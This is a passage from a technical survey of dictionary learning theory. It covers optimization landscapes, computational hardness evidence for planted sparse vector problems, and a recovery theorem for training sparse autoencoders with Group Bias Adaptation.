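3θ(1 − θ) Σ ⟨aᵢ, q⟩⁴ + 3θ² (Σ ⟨aᵢ, q⟩²)².

The first sum tends to be large near atoms. If A is a unit-norm tight frame, with AAᵀ = (m/n)I, the second sum equals m/n for every q, so only the first affects the search.

This is the d = 4 case of the polynomial that Barak and colleagues maximized with sum-of-squares methods. They thought local search was unlikely to work because correlated supports add an error that never disappears. Here independent coefficients and a tight frame turn the whole error into a constant. Independence also explains why the theorem can allow θ up to 1/3, or almost n nonzeros per sample when m = 3n, because it makes the problem an instance of independent component analysis, which does not depend on sparsity in the same way. The shape of the coefficient distribution also matters, because the first sum is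 multiplied by E[x⁴] − 3E[x²]², where x is one coefficient. For nonzero coefficients of ±1, this factor is θ − 3θ², which turns negative once θ exceeds 1/3, and the atoms stop being maxima.

In the best case, the only local maxima are the atoms and their negatives. An example is the dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions that point along the diagonals of a cube, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3. These atoms form a unit-norm tight frame with coherence 1/3, and the first sum simplifies to (4/9)(3 − 2Σqⱼ⁴), where qⱼ are the coordinates of q. The sum is 1.04 at the atoms, 0.89 at saddle points such as (1, 1, 0)/√2, and 0.44 at its minima on the coordinate axes.

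The landscape can become useless when coherence is higher. For example, three atoms in the plane whose lines are 60° apart also form a unit-norm tight frame, with coherence 1/2. But Σ⟨aᵢ, q⟩⁴ equals 9/8 in every direction, so the objective contains no information about where the atoms are.

### Two regions of the sphere

The theorem of Qu and colleagues requires a unit-norm tight frame with coherence ρ below 1/40, Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with θ between 1/m and 1/3, and m/n below a limit that approaches 3 as ρ shrinks. Write ζᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, q⟩. The proof splits the sphere according to whether

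¼ Σ ζᵢ⁴ ≥ ξ ρ^(2/3) (Σ |ζᵢ|³)^(2/3),

where ξ is a constant above 64. The inequality holds when a few atoms dominate the inner products with q, and fails when the inner products are spread over many atoms.

In the region where it holds, the stationary points are easy to describe. With unlimited data, q is stationary when Σ ζᵢ³aᵢ is a multiple of q. Taking the inner product with aⱼ gives

ζⱼ³ − αζⱼ + (a sum over the other atoms) = 0, where α = Σ ζᵢ⁴.

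The last term is at most ρ Σ |ζᵢ|³ in magnitude. The inequality above makes this much smaller than α^(3/2), so every ζⱼ must be close to 0, √α or −√α. If exactly one is large, q is close to an atom. If several are large, q lies midway between those atoms and is a saddle point from which the objective rises towards any one of them. Qu and colleagues proved that a stationary point in this region either has such an escape direction or has an inner product of at least 1 − 5ξ^(−3/2) with a signed atom. With ξ = 64 this lower bound is 0.99, which corresponds to a column-wise error of at most 0.14. This part of the proof allows m/n up to ξ^(3/2)/8, which is at least 64.

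The limit near 3 comes from the other region, where the proof shows that no point is a local maximum. A short calculation explains the number. Along the sphere, the curvature of ¼ Σ ζᵢ⁴ in a unit direction v perpendicular to q is

3 Σ ζᵢ²⟨aᵢ, v⟩² − Σ ζᵢ⁴.

Let a₁ be the atom with the largest |ζᵢ|, and let v point from q towards a₁. Then ⟨a₁, v⟩² = 1 − ζ₁², so the first term is at least 3ζ₁²(1 − ζ₁²). The second term is at most ζ₁² Σ ζᵢ² = ζ₁²m/n. The objective therefore curves upward towards a₁ whenever m/n < 3(1 − ζ₁²). If q is far from every atom, ζ₁² is small and the condition is approximately m/n < 3.

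The condition in the theorem is much stricter than this calculation suggests. As printed, it is

m/n ≤ 3 / (1 + 6ρ + 6ξ^(3/5)ρ^(2/5)).

At ρ = 1/40 the right side is 0.17, which excludes every overcomplete dictionary. For m = 2n the coherence must be below about 0.000004, which by the Welch bound requires more than 30 billion dimensions. The algorithm also needs on the order of θ(m/n)⁴n⁶ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, partly because fourth powers let rare large samples dominate the average. For n = 64, m = 192 and θ = 0.1, that is about 6 × 10¹¹ samples.

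The theorem describes the landscape but does not bound the running time. Known results on strict-saddle objectives imply that gradient methods started at random points eventually reach a local maximum, and hence the neighbourhood of an atom. Proving that they do so in polynomial time would require lower bounds on slope and curvature throughout the sphere, not only at stationary points, and Qu and colleagues leave this to future work. For overcomplete dictionaries, the result therefore falls short of the guarantees in earlier sections, though it covers denser samples.

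Qu and colleagues came closer to a full algorithm for convolutional dictionaries, whose atoms are all the shifted copies of a few short patterns called filters. Preconditioning makes such a dictionary a tight frame, but its atoms may then differ in length, and spurious maxima may exist in the region where the inner products are spread out. The algorithm avoids that region by starting from a preconditioned sample, which already has larger inner products with the few atoms it contains. They proved that the search then stays in the good region and converges to a shifted copy of one filter, with a small constant error. The proof requires much sparser data, with θ at most about m^(−2/3) for typical filters, or about m^(1/3) nonzeros per sample.

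### Many more atoms on a small part of the sphere

Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, had studied the same sum, Σ⟨aᵢ, q⟩⁴, for random Gaussian atoms. Their result covers m between n^(1+ε) and n^(2−ε) for a small constant ε, far beyond 3n. It assumes the learner knows the sum exactly, so it does not account for sampling error.

If the atoms are scaled to length about one, the sum averages 3m/n² at a random q and is close to 1 at an atom. Ge and Ma proved that the region where the sum exceeds 3m/n² by any fixed percentage contains exactly 2m local maxima, one near each signed atom. For n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, 3m/n² is 0.012, so the region includes points where the sum is only about 1% of its value at an atom. Gradient ascent from any point in the region finds an atom in polynomial time, with an error of about √(m/n³), or 0.001 at this size, ignoring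 constants and logarithms.

The proof bounds the expected number of local maxima without locating them. It uses the Kac-Rice formula, which expresses the expected number in a region as an integral over that region. At each point, the integrand combines the probability density of a zero slope with the expected size of the curvature when the function bends downward in every direction. Ge and Ma could not evaluate the integral exactly, but they showed that it is far below 1 over the part of their set away from all atoms. Since the number of maxima must be a whole number, there are none in that part with high probability. They analysed the neighbourhoods of the atoms separately.

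The result does not cover a random start. In high dimensions the sum is almost the same at nearly every point on the sphere, so very few points exceed the average by a fixed percentage. Qu and colleagues note that the fraction of such points shrinks geometrically with n. Ge and Ma conjecture that a constant number of gradient steps from a random start is enough to reach a slightly larger set, for which they proved the same result.

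| Result | Dictionary | Samples for fixed θ, up to logarithms | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | complete, θ < 1/3 | n⁹κ⁸, or n^5.5 if orthogonal | exact recovery of all atoms from any start |
| Bai and colleagues | orthogonal, θ ≤ 1/2 | n⁴ | all atoms to any accuracy, from random starts |
| Qu and colleagues | incoherent tight frame, m/n below 3 | (m/n)⁴n⁶ | no spurious maxima on the whole sphere |
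| Ge and Ma | random, m up to almost n² | exact sum assumed | no spurious maxima above the random level |

### Experiments beyond the proved ratio

Qu and colleagues tested how overcomplete a dictionary can be before the search fails. They maximized Σ⟨aᵢ, q⟩⁴ directly, which corresponds to unlimited data, from random starts on randomly generated tight frames. Their method repeatedly replaces q with Σ⟨aᵢ, q⟩³aᵢ, rescaled to length one. It found an atom until m reached roughly n². For n = 64 that is about 4,096 atoms, whereas a limit of 3n would be 192. A run succeeded if q had an inner product above 0.95 with some atom, which allows a column-wise error of up to 0.32.

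A rough calculation for random dictionaries is consistent with a limit on m near n². The argument for m/n < 3 ignored every atom except a₁ in the first sum. At a typical point of the sphere, the other atoms add about 3m/n² to that sum, which cancels the subtracted term Σ ζᵢ⁴ whatever the ratio m/n. This leaves 3ζ₁², or about 6(log m)/n. Random fluctuations in the two sums are of order √m/n², so they become comparable to this term only when m is near n², ignoring logarithms. A proof must also cover atypical points, where the argument is still loose. To explain the experiments, Qu and colleagues consider that spurious maxima may exist for large m/n but random starts somehow avoid them, or that there are none, and they lean towards the second explanation.

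In finite-data experiments with m fixed at 3n and p at 50,000, the search worked up to θ of about 0.3, with no clear change as n grew. It needed more samples when m/n was larger.

### From one atom to all of them

Each run returns a single atom. For a complete dictionary, preconditioning makes the atoms nearly perpendicular, so the algorithm can restrict later runs to directions perpendicular to the atoms it has already found. In the overcomplete case, this restriction would also remove part of every remaining atom, and no directions would be left after n atoms.

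The alternative is to run the search again from new random starts and discard duplicates. If every atom is equally likely to turn up, about m log m runs find them all, which is about 730,000 runs for m = 65,536. The atoms of an orthogonal dictionary are equally likely by symmetry. In an overcomplete dictionary, far fewer starting points may lead to some atoms than to others, and the theorem of Qu and colleagues does not rule this out. In their experiments with n = 64, order m log m runs did recover the full dictionary.

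Ge and Ma point out that a learner with access to the sum Σ⟨aᵢ, q⟩⁴ can subtract ⟨b, q⟩⁴ for each atom b it has found and search the remainder. This prevents the search from returning to the same atom, but any error in b stays in the objective for later searches. With an error of 0.14, the largest that the theorem of Qu and colleagues allows, the subtraction could leave up to about 18% of the atom's peak height.

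## Evidence that some regimes are computationally hard

Every algorithm described so far fails or loses its guarantee when the codes are too dense or the samples too few. That doesn't show that a better algorithm would fail too. Stronger evidence would be a proof that no efficient algorithm, or at least none in a broad class, can solve the problem in these regimes.

### Worst-case inputs

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, studied the problem as pure optimization: given Y, find A and X with AX = Y and as few nonzeros in X as possible. He proved that this is NP-hard even when A is square. Many people had already believed it because the usual algorithms solve NP-hard sparse recovery problems at every step, but a hard step in those algorithms doesn't show that the problem itself is hard.

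The proof starts from matrix sparsification, the problem of finding an invertible matrix B that minimizes the number of nonzeros in BM, where M is a given matrix with independent rows. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) have eight nonzeros in total. Subtracting the first row from the second gives (0, 0, 0, −1, 1) and reduces the total to six. Earlier work had proved this problem NP-hard by encoding a graph-partitioning problem in a matrix of zeros and ones. Tillmann sets Y = M. Any square dictionary A with AX = Y then gives X = A⁻¹M, so if A makes X as sparse as possible, A⁻¹ is the best B.

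Approximation is also hard. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the smallest number of nonzeros, unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. This factor grows faster than any power of log n.

ER-SpUD solves this sparsification problem in polynomial time when the coefficients are random and sparse enough. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which requires only that some inputs be hard. Tillmann's inputs encode graphs, and their best codes need not be sparse. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a realistic data distribution may give such inputs negligible probability.

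### Limits that belonged to one method

A proof that one method fails on random data may also reflect a limit of that method, not of the problem. ER-SpUD and clustering both stop working near √n nonzeros per sample, but later algorithms work with more nonzeros.

The choice of objective function can also create an obstacle for local search. Maleki and colleagues describe a standard cost function for finding a hidden group in a network. Its good solutions form clusters that local search cannot move between, even where the problem is easy. A modified cost function removes this obstacle.

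### One sparse vector in a random subspace

Researchers study hardness on random data by looking for a statistical-computational gap, a range where the data determine the answer but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. The standard example, which Wein (2025) describes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, is a random network with a hidden clique, a group whose members are all connected to one another. In a network of a million people where each pair is connected with probability one half, exhaustive search can find a hidden clique of slightly more than 40 people, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need one of about 1,000.

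The planted sparse vector problem is the closest well-studied relative of dictionary learning. The learner receives an n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space, spanned by one sparse vector v and n − 1 random Gaussian vectors, and must find v. Each entry of v is nonzero with probability θ. For a complete dictionary, the row space of Y is also an n-dimensional subspace, but it is spanned entirely by planted sparse vectors, the n rows of X.

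The problem can also be described in terms of p samples, each a vector in n dimensions. Each sample's component along a hidden direction u is an entry of v, and the sample is Gaussian noise in every direction perpendicular to u. Once u is known, projecting the samples onto it gives v.

When v is very sparse, its support can be found from the lengths of the samples. If the data are scaled so that the noise has variance 1 in each direction and a nonzero entry of v has a mean square of 1/θ, then the squared length of a sample averages about n, with a standard deviation of about √(2n). A nonzero entry adds about 1/θ to the squared length. For n = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 90, while a nonzero entry adds 200 when θ = 0.005 but only 20 when θ = 0.05. In the denser case, the length of a single sample is therefore very weak evidence of a nonzero entry. This method works when θ is well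 below 1/√n, or equivalently when k = θn is well below √n.

Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, analysed a method that averages over samples instead. In their scaling, where v has length about one and the noise has variance 1/p in each direction, the method computes

M = Σ (‖y‖² − (n − 1)/p) yyᵀ − (3/p) I.

Samples with a nonzero entry of v get slightly more weight on average, so the leading eigenvector of M is close to u. Mao and Wein proved that this method recovers v when p is well above both n and n²θ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 4,096 and θ = 0.05, n²θ² is about 42,000.

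With unlimited computing time, on the order of n samples are enough as long as θ is below a small constant. A gap therefore seems to appear once θ exceeds 1/√n, because n²θ² is then larger than n.

### Lower bounds from low-degree polynomials

To argue that the gap is real, Mao and Wein considered the easier task of detection, which asks only whether the subspace contains a sparse vector or is completely random. They studied tests that compute a polynomial f of the data and compare it with a threshold. The advantage of degree D is the largest value of

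|average of f with v − average of f without v| / (standard deviation of f without v)

over all polynomials of degree at most D. If it stays bounded as the problem grows, no such polynomial clearly separates the two cases. Degrees slightly above log p matter most because they cover a large class of spectral methods: the trace of a high power of a matrix closely tracks its largest eigenvalue, and a power of order log p is enough.

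Mao and Wein proved that for Bernoulli-Gaussian v, the advantage stays bounded for every degree up to any fixed power of log p when

nθ ≥ √p (log p)^C,

where C depends on that power. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the range p < n²θ², exactly where their spectral method stops working. They also proved that a good estimate of v would solve the detection problem, because a sparse vector has a smaller ℓ1 norm than a Gaussian vector of the same length. If detection is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms, recovery is therefore hard too. The theorem itself doesn't rule out estimating v with low-degree polynomials.

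### Lower bounds from statistical queries

In the statistical query model, an algorithm never sees individual samples. It chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and asks an oracle for the function's average over the data distribution. An adversary may shift each answer by about the sampling error of p samples:

max(1/p, √(q(1 − q)/p)), where q is the true average.

With q = 0.1 and p = 10,000, the answer can be wrong by 0.003. An algorithm's complexity is the number of queries it makes.

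Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, proved that detection takes more than polynomially many queries when θ is well above 1/√n and

θ²n^1.99 ≤ p ≤ θ²n²/polylog(n).

In their version, the nonzero entries of v have equal magnitude and random signs. At the lower end of the range, the algorithm needs about exp(n^0.001) queries. This number is under 3 for any practical n and exceeds n only when n has nearly 4,000 digits, so the result describes only asymptotic growth.

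This threshold agrees with Mao and Wein's but does not independently confirm it, because Ding and Hua obtained their bound by strengthening the low-degree analysis and applying a theorem that converts low-degree bounds into statistical query bounds. The query model can also overstate how many samples efficient algorithms need. Maleki and colleagues cite a fourth-order tensor problem in d dimensions where query algorithms need order d³ samples but a spectral method needs only about d².

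### Lattice reduction beats the predictions

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, solved the planted problem at any density in polynomial time with n + 1 samples when the entries of v are exact multiples of a known number, such as when they are all −1, 0 or 1. Even a learner who already knows v cannot determine u from n − 1 samples.

The method exploits the fact that any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. Take the samples (0.2, 1.1), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−2.2, 0.4) in the plane. They satisfy

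1 × (0.2, 1.1) − 2.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−2.2, 0.4) = 0.

Taking the inner product of both sides with u gives v₁ − 2.5v₂ + v₃ = 0, which no longer contains u. Its shortest nonzero integer solution is (1, 0, −1), up to sign. Setting the samples' inner products with u to these values gives u = (0.6, 0.8).

Finding the shortest integer solution is difficult in high dimensions, and the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) lattice reduction algorithm guarantees only a solution within an exponential factor of the shortest. That guarantee is enough here because, with high probability, every solution that is not a multiple of v is longer than the shortest by more than that factor.

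This result weakens both kinds of lower bound as evidence of hardness for noiseless discrete data. LLL also needs fewer samples than sum-of-squares methods, which provably fail with well under n^1.5 samples when every entry of v is ±1. At n = 4,096 and θ = 0.05, LLL needs 4,097 samples, while the low-degree threshold is about 42,000.

The method requires extreme precision. Ding and Hua note that lattice methods tolerate noise of size at most exp(−cn) along u, for some constant c. If c = 1 and n = 64, that is about 10⁻²⁸, a trillion times smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Zadik and colleagues expect noise that is inverse-polynomial in n to break their algorithm, whereas Ding and Hua's lower bound still holds with noise below n⁻¹⁰⁰. The method also doesn't apply to Gaussian coefficients, which are not multiples of a common number.

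There is evidence that noise of this size makes a related problem hard for every algorithm. In that problem, the samples lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a hidden direction. If the layers are one over a polynomial in n thick, an efficient solution would give efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. Zadik and colleagues solve the version with infinitely thin layers.

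### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that low-degree tests correctly predict hardness for sufficiently symmetric problems whose noise is independent of the signal. The LLL result does not contradict this, because the Gaussian noise in the planted vector data has no component along u and so is not independent of the signal. Mao and Wein still expect n²θ² to be the true threshold for Gaussian coefficients, and for ±1 coefficients with a little Gaussian noise added.

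Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) have since disproved the general conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They used error-correcting codes to construct random networks that polynomials of even very high degree cannot distinguish from pure noise. A quasipolynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them, and it tolerates a constant rate of noise. The researchers concluded that a small advantage for such polynomials may still count as evidence of hardness, but needs more careful interpretation.

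Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a counterexample that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, using ChatGPT models to help with the proofs. (This is Songtao Mao, not the Cheng Mao of Mao and Wein.) The algorithm builds a matrix from products of selected data entries and computes its rank. The rank is lower than it would be for pure noise, even after random values replace a small constant fraction of the entries. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but it is unclear how to do that.

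*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a counterexample that is more like an ordinary statistics problem. A small fraction of the samples lies on a line or at a single point, while the rest spread over the whole space. Low-degree polynomials fail to detect this structure, but an algorithm can find it by looking for small groups of samples that are almost linearly dependent. Luh and Vu's method for very sparse dictionaries uses a similar idea when it groups samples that are multiples of one another.

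The same trick does not solve the planted sparse vector problem. Samples where v has a zero entry lie in the subspace perpendicular to u, which has n − 1 dimensions, so a test for linear dependence needs n such samples. With n = 4,096 and θ = 0.05, the probability that v has a zero entry in all of n random samples is about 10⁻⁹¹. Jia and Vijayaraghavan likewise distinguish their problem from the search for a single hidden direction, which researchers still believe to be hard in general.

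The case for hardness with Gaussian coefficients therefore rests on a proof that covers many algorithms and on the lack of any known exception, and no longer on a general conjecture.

### From one planted vector to a dictionary

There appears to be no low-degree or statistical query lower bound for overcomplete dictionary learning itself. Mao and Wein describe their results as specific to a single planted vector, and the results do not transfer automatically even to complete dictionaries.

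Lower bounds for the planted problem would carry over to dictionary learning if the planted problem were a special case of it. That case would have a complete dictionary, with one sparse coefficient and n − 1 coefficients that are always active and Gaussian. The recovery theorems exclude such data, and no method could identify the other n − 1 atoms. The lower bounds would apply to an algorithm guaranteed to find any atom with a sparse coefficient, regardless of how the other coefficients behave, but none of the theorems covered here gives that guarantee.

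Having n sparse rows could make the problem easier, since finding any one of them is progress. It also changes which methods work. Mao and Wein's matrix M identifies u because u is the only unusual direction. For an orthogonal dictionary with independent, identically distributed, symmetric coefficients, every atom contributes equally to M, so the average of M is a multiple of the identity and contains no information about the atoms.

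The guarantee for lattice reduction does not transfer either. When X has integer entries, every row and every sum of rows satisfies the integer equation. A sum of two rows is only about √2 times as long as one row, so an algorithm that comes within an exponential factor of the shortest solution may return a sum of rows instead of a single row.

For overcomplete dictionaries, the row space of Y no longer contains the rows of X, so the comparison with planted vectors does not apply.

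Some evidence for a √n limit comes from the easier problem where A is known. *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) studies sparse regression, which amounts to decoding one noisy sample with a known dictionary. For certain random dictionaries with strongly correlated atoms, exhaustive search works when n is of order k log m. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that needs n of order k² log m, and low-degree evidence that this is nearly the best an efficient algorithm can do. Efficient decoding with these dictionaries would therefore stop working near k = √n. The limit does not apply to dictionaries with the RIP.

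### Samples for uniqueness and samples for algorithms

For complete dictionaries, the table compares the number of samples that makes the factorization unique with the number that a polynomial-time algorithm provably needs. It omits constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Enough to determine the answer | Enough for a proved polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One planted Gaussian sparse vector, θ above 1/√n | n | n²θ² |
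| One planted vector with entries −1, 0 or 1, no noise | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| Complete dictionary, θ up to 1/√n | n log n | n |
| Orthogonal dictionary, small constant θ | n log n | n⁴ |

The third row comes from the all-pairs version of ER-SpUD and the last from the subgradient method of Bai and colleagues. Complete dictionaries therefore show no gap beyond constants and logarithms when θ is below 1/√n. For denser codes the proofs leave a large gap, but in simulations by Sun and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, the algorithms succeeded with about n² samples, fewer than the proofs require. If the planted-vector threshold n²θ² also applied to dictionaries, it would be of order n² for constant θ. The agreement is suggestive, but the simulations did not show that fewer samples would fail, and no argument connects the two problems.

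Counting unknowns gives a rough minimum for the number of samples needed to learn an overcomplete dictionary. Each sample provides n numbers but adds k unknown coefficients, and the dictionary itself has m(n − 1) unknowns. When the coefficients are continuous, the learner therefore needs at least m(n − 1)/(n − k) samples. With n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 200, that is about 69,000 samples, whereas SPORADIC needs around 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

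The true requirement could lie anywhere between these figures. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's uniqueness theorem doesn't narrow the range, because it assumes that every triple of atoms appears together in some samples. With random supports, meeting this condition takes about a billion samples, more than the estimate for SPORADIC.

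## An autoencoder training rule with a recovery theorem

Researchers who study language models train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by gradient descent from random weights and rarely use the algorithms above. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training rule called Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), applies it to language models, and proves that a simplified version recovers the dictionary. The theorem requires no warm start, but it requires an enormous number of SAE units.

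### Earlier theorems on shallow autoencoders

*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) gave conditions on the regularizer and the activation function that encourage sparse codes. ReLU and sigmoid units satisfy them. These conditions do not imply recovery, because a sparse code can still be the wrong one.

In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) studied a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights (the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix). For nonnegative codes, they proved that a network close enough to the true dictionary activates exactly the right units, and that the expected gradient of its reconstruction error is negligible. The theorem requires both the column-wise error and the coherence to be below about 1/k². A random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536 meets the coherence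 condition only up to k = 3. Because the gradient is negligible throughout this neighbourhood, the theorem does not show that gradient descent would move towards the true dictionary, although their simulations suggested a local minimum nearby.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved convergence from a warm start. They analysed the full gradient of the tied network, including the part that passes through the encoder, which the neurally plausible rule of Arora and colleagues omits. With unlimited data and an initial column-wise error below a small constant times 1/log n, the weights converge geometrically to a small neighbourhood of A.

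Suppose the nonzero coefficients all equal 1, k = 10, the atoms are sufficiently incoherent and the current column-wise error is 0.05. A ReLU layer then finds the correct support if each unit's bias is between −0.79 and −0.16. This interval shrinks as the error grows and vanishes at an error of about 0.14.

### The data model and identifiability

Chen and colleagues write the data as X = HV, with one sample per row. In the notation used here this is Y = AX, with nonnegative coefficients. Each sample's code has length one and at most k nonzeros, where k stays constant as m grows. They also require the following:

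- When an atom is present, its coefficient is on average at least a constant.
- Of the samples that use a given atom, far fewer than a fraction 1/√m also use any other given atom.
- The coherence tends to zero.

For m = 65,536, the second condition means that any two atoms appear together in well under 1 in 256 of the samples that use either. It also sets a minimum sample size, because two atoms that appear together even once violate the condition unless each appears in far more than 256 samples. With k = 5 and equally common atoms, the sample size p must therefore be well above 3.4 million.

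Features that depend on one another can violate this condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dataset containing only the vectors a + b and a − b, so a never appears alone. Two units pointing along a + b and a − b reconstruct the data perfectly, so separating a from b would not lower the reconstruction error.

An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), also defined when such data determine the features. Under its definition, a dictionary is ε-identifiable if every other factorization that meets the same conditions has a separate group of atoms for each true atom, with some nonnegative combination of the group having cosine similarity at least 1 − ε with that atom. A factorization may therefore split one atom into several, and the number of atoms need not be known in advance. That version proved that data meeting the conditions have an identifiable dictionary,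 with ε tending to zero. The published version keeps the conditions but omits this theorem, and its subtitle refers to "theory-grounded" instead of "provable" feature recovery.

### Group Bias Adaptation

GBA trains a tied-weight SAE on the reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. Unit j is active on a sample y when

⟨wⱼ, y − b_pre⟩ + bⱼ > 0,

where b_pre is a learned vector that centres the data. The same vector wⱼ serves as the unit's decoder direction, multiplied by a learned output scale.

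The biases control sparsity. If ⟨wⱼ, y − b_pre⟩ has a standard normal distribution, for example, a bias of −1.28 makes the unit active on 10% of samples, and a bias of −3.09 on 0.1%. GBA gives each unit a target frequency and alternates between two operations:

1. Update everything except the biases with an ordinary optimizer, while recording how often each unit is active and its largest pre-activation r (the value on the left of the inequality above).
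2. About every 50 steps, adjust the biases. If a unit is active more often than its target, subtract 0.01r from its bias. If it is almost never active, add 0.01 times the average r of its group. Biases always stay between −1 and 0.

The target works as an upper limit, because the rule leaves a unit alone when its frequency is below the target but not close to zero. A unit can still exceed this limit once its bias has reached −1.

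Atoms occur at different frequencies, which are unknown in advance. GBA therefore divides the units into equal groups, ten by default, with target frequencies in a geometric sequence such as 10%, 5%, 2.5%. Any atom frequency within the range of these targets is then close to one of them.

### The recovery theorem

The theorem covers a single group of M units with one activation frequency q. In its simplest form, each sample contains k atoms chosen uniformly at random, each with coefficient 1/√k. Up to logarithmic factors, and for small constants ε and ς, the conditions are:

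- The entries of A are independent standard normal variables, so the atoms have length about √n instead of one.
- The initial weight vectors are independent and uniformly random on the unit sphere.
- The number of units M is at least m · q^(−k/(1−ε)²).
- The frequency q is at least 1/m and at most the smallest of m^(−(1+1/k)/2), m^(−2(1+ε)²/k) and n^(1−ς)/m.
- The learning rate is at least of order 1/(qp).

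With probability at least 1 − m^(−4ε), after at most 1/ς steps, every atom has at least one unit whose weight vector has cosine similarity 1 − o(1) with it. The o(1) term tends to zero as the problem grows, but the theorem gives no rate. For m = 65,536 and ε = 0.05, the bound allows a failure probability of up to 11%.

The required width M grows quickly with k. When n is above about √m, the largest allowed q is about m^(−(1+1/k)/2), so M must be at least about m^((k+3)/2). Ignoring constants, m = 65,536 requires 3 × 10¹⁴ units at k = 3 and 2 × 10¹⁹ at k = 5. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but the clustering algorithm of Arora and colleagues allows k to grow like a power of m. The conditions also exclude k = 1 and k = 2, because m^(−2(1+ε)²/k) is below 1/m for those values and no q satisfies them.

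A more general version lets coefficients and frequencies vary, provided each atom's frequency is within a logarithmic factor of the most common atom's. The exponent k in the width becomes 1/h², where h is a level that the atom's coefficient reaches in a non-negligible fraction of its samples. If an atom's coefficient reaches 1/2 that often, its exponent is at most 4, however many other atoms the samples contain.

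Chen and colleagues describe this as the first recovery guarantee for SAE training. Nguyen and colleagues already had a convergence theorem for tied autoencoders, so the new part is the random initialization. The conclusion is weaker than in most of the dictionary learning theorems above, because the network has far more units than atoms and the theorem does not establish what the surplus units learn or give a way to tell them apart from the correct ones.

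### How the proof works

The analysed network has an output scale close to zero, so its reconstruction is negligible and the units do not influence one another. Training M units is therefore in effect running the same procedure from M random starts. Each step moves a unit's weight vector towards a weighted sum of the samples that activate the unit, then rescales the vector to length one. This is close to Christie and colleagues' Iterative Atom Refinement, which averages the samples most correlated with the current direction.

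**A lucky start.** The inner product of a random unit vector with an atom is approximately standard normal. Among M/m random units, the largest such inner product is about √(2 log(M/m)). In a sample that contains the atom, the atom contributes 1/√k of this to the pre-activation. The bias sets a threshold of about √(2 log(1/q)), so the atom can activate the unit by itself if

√(2 log(M/m)) ≥ √k · √(2 log(1/q)), that is, M ≥ m · q^(−k).

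The same unit's inner product with every other atom is at most about 2√(log m). The limit q ≤ m^(−2(1+ε)²/k) raises the threshold enough that no other atom can by itself activate the unit.

**Nearly Gaussian pre-activations.** At the start, ⟨w, y⟩ is approximately standard normal because w is random and independent of A. Training makes w depend on A, but in a few steps w can depend on only a few projections of A, and the rest of A remains as random as before. The distribution of ⟨w, y⟩ over the samples therefore stays nearly normal. A fixed bias then keeps the activation frequency close to q, so the analysis can leave out bias adaptation.

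**Growing alignment.** About qp samples activate the unit, and they all pull it towards its current direction because they have large inner products with it. About θp samples contain the target atom and pull it towards that atom. If α is the cosine similarity between the unit and the atom, then apart from noise and logarithmic factors

1/α_new ≤ 1 + (q/(θn)) · 1/α_old.

The limit q ≤ n^(1−ς)/m makes q/(θn) at most about n^(−ς). Since 1/α starts near √n, it falls to about 1 within 1/ς steps. For n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 5, the largest allowed q is 0.0013. At this value, a unit that just meets the starting condition has α of about 0.11, and one step raises it to about 0.96.

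The noise comes from the other atoms in the active samples. By a rough calculation, each of these atoms appears in about qθp of the active samples. About m such atoms point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their combined contribution is of order √m · qθp. For this to be smaller than the target atom's contribution of θp, q must also be below about 1/√m.

### The analysed rule and the practical one

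| | Analysed version | Version used on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | fixed | adjusted about every 50 steps |
| Target frequencies | one | 3 to 20 groups |
| Output scale | close to zero | learned |
| Activation function | smooth approximation to ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Optimizer | gradient over all samples, then rescaling | AdamW on small batches |
| Units | about m^((k+3)/2) or more | 66,000 |

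JumpReLU outputs ⟨w, y − b_pre⟩ unchanged when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so a very negative bias does not shrink the code. In tests on a language model, GBA achieved its best balance of sparsity and reconstruction only with JumpReLU.

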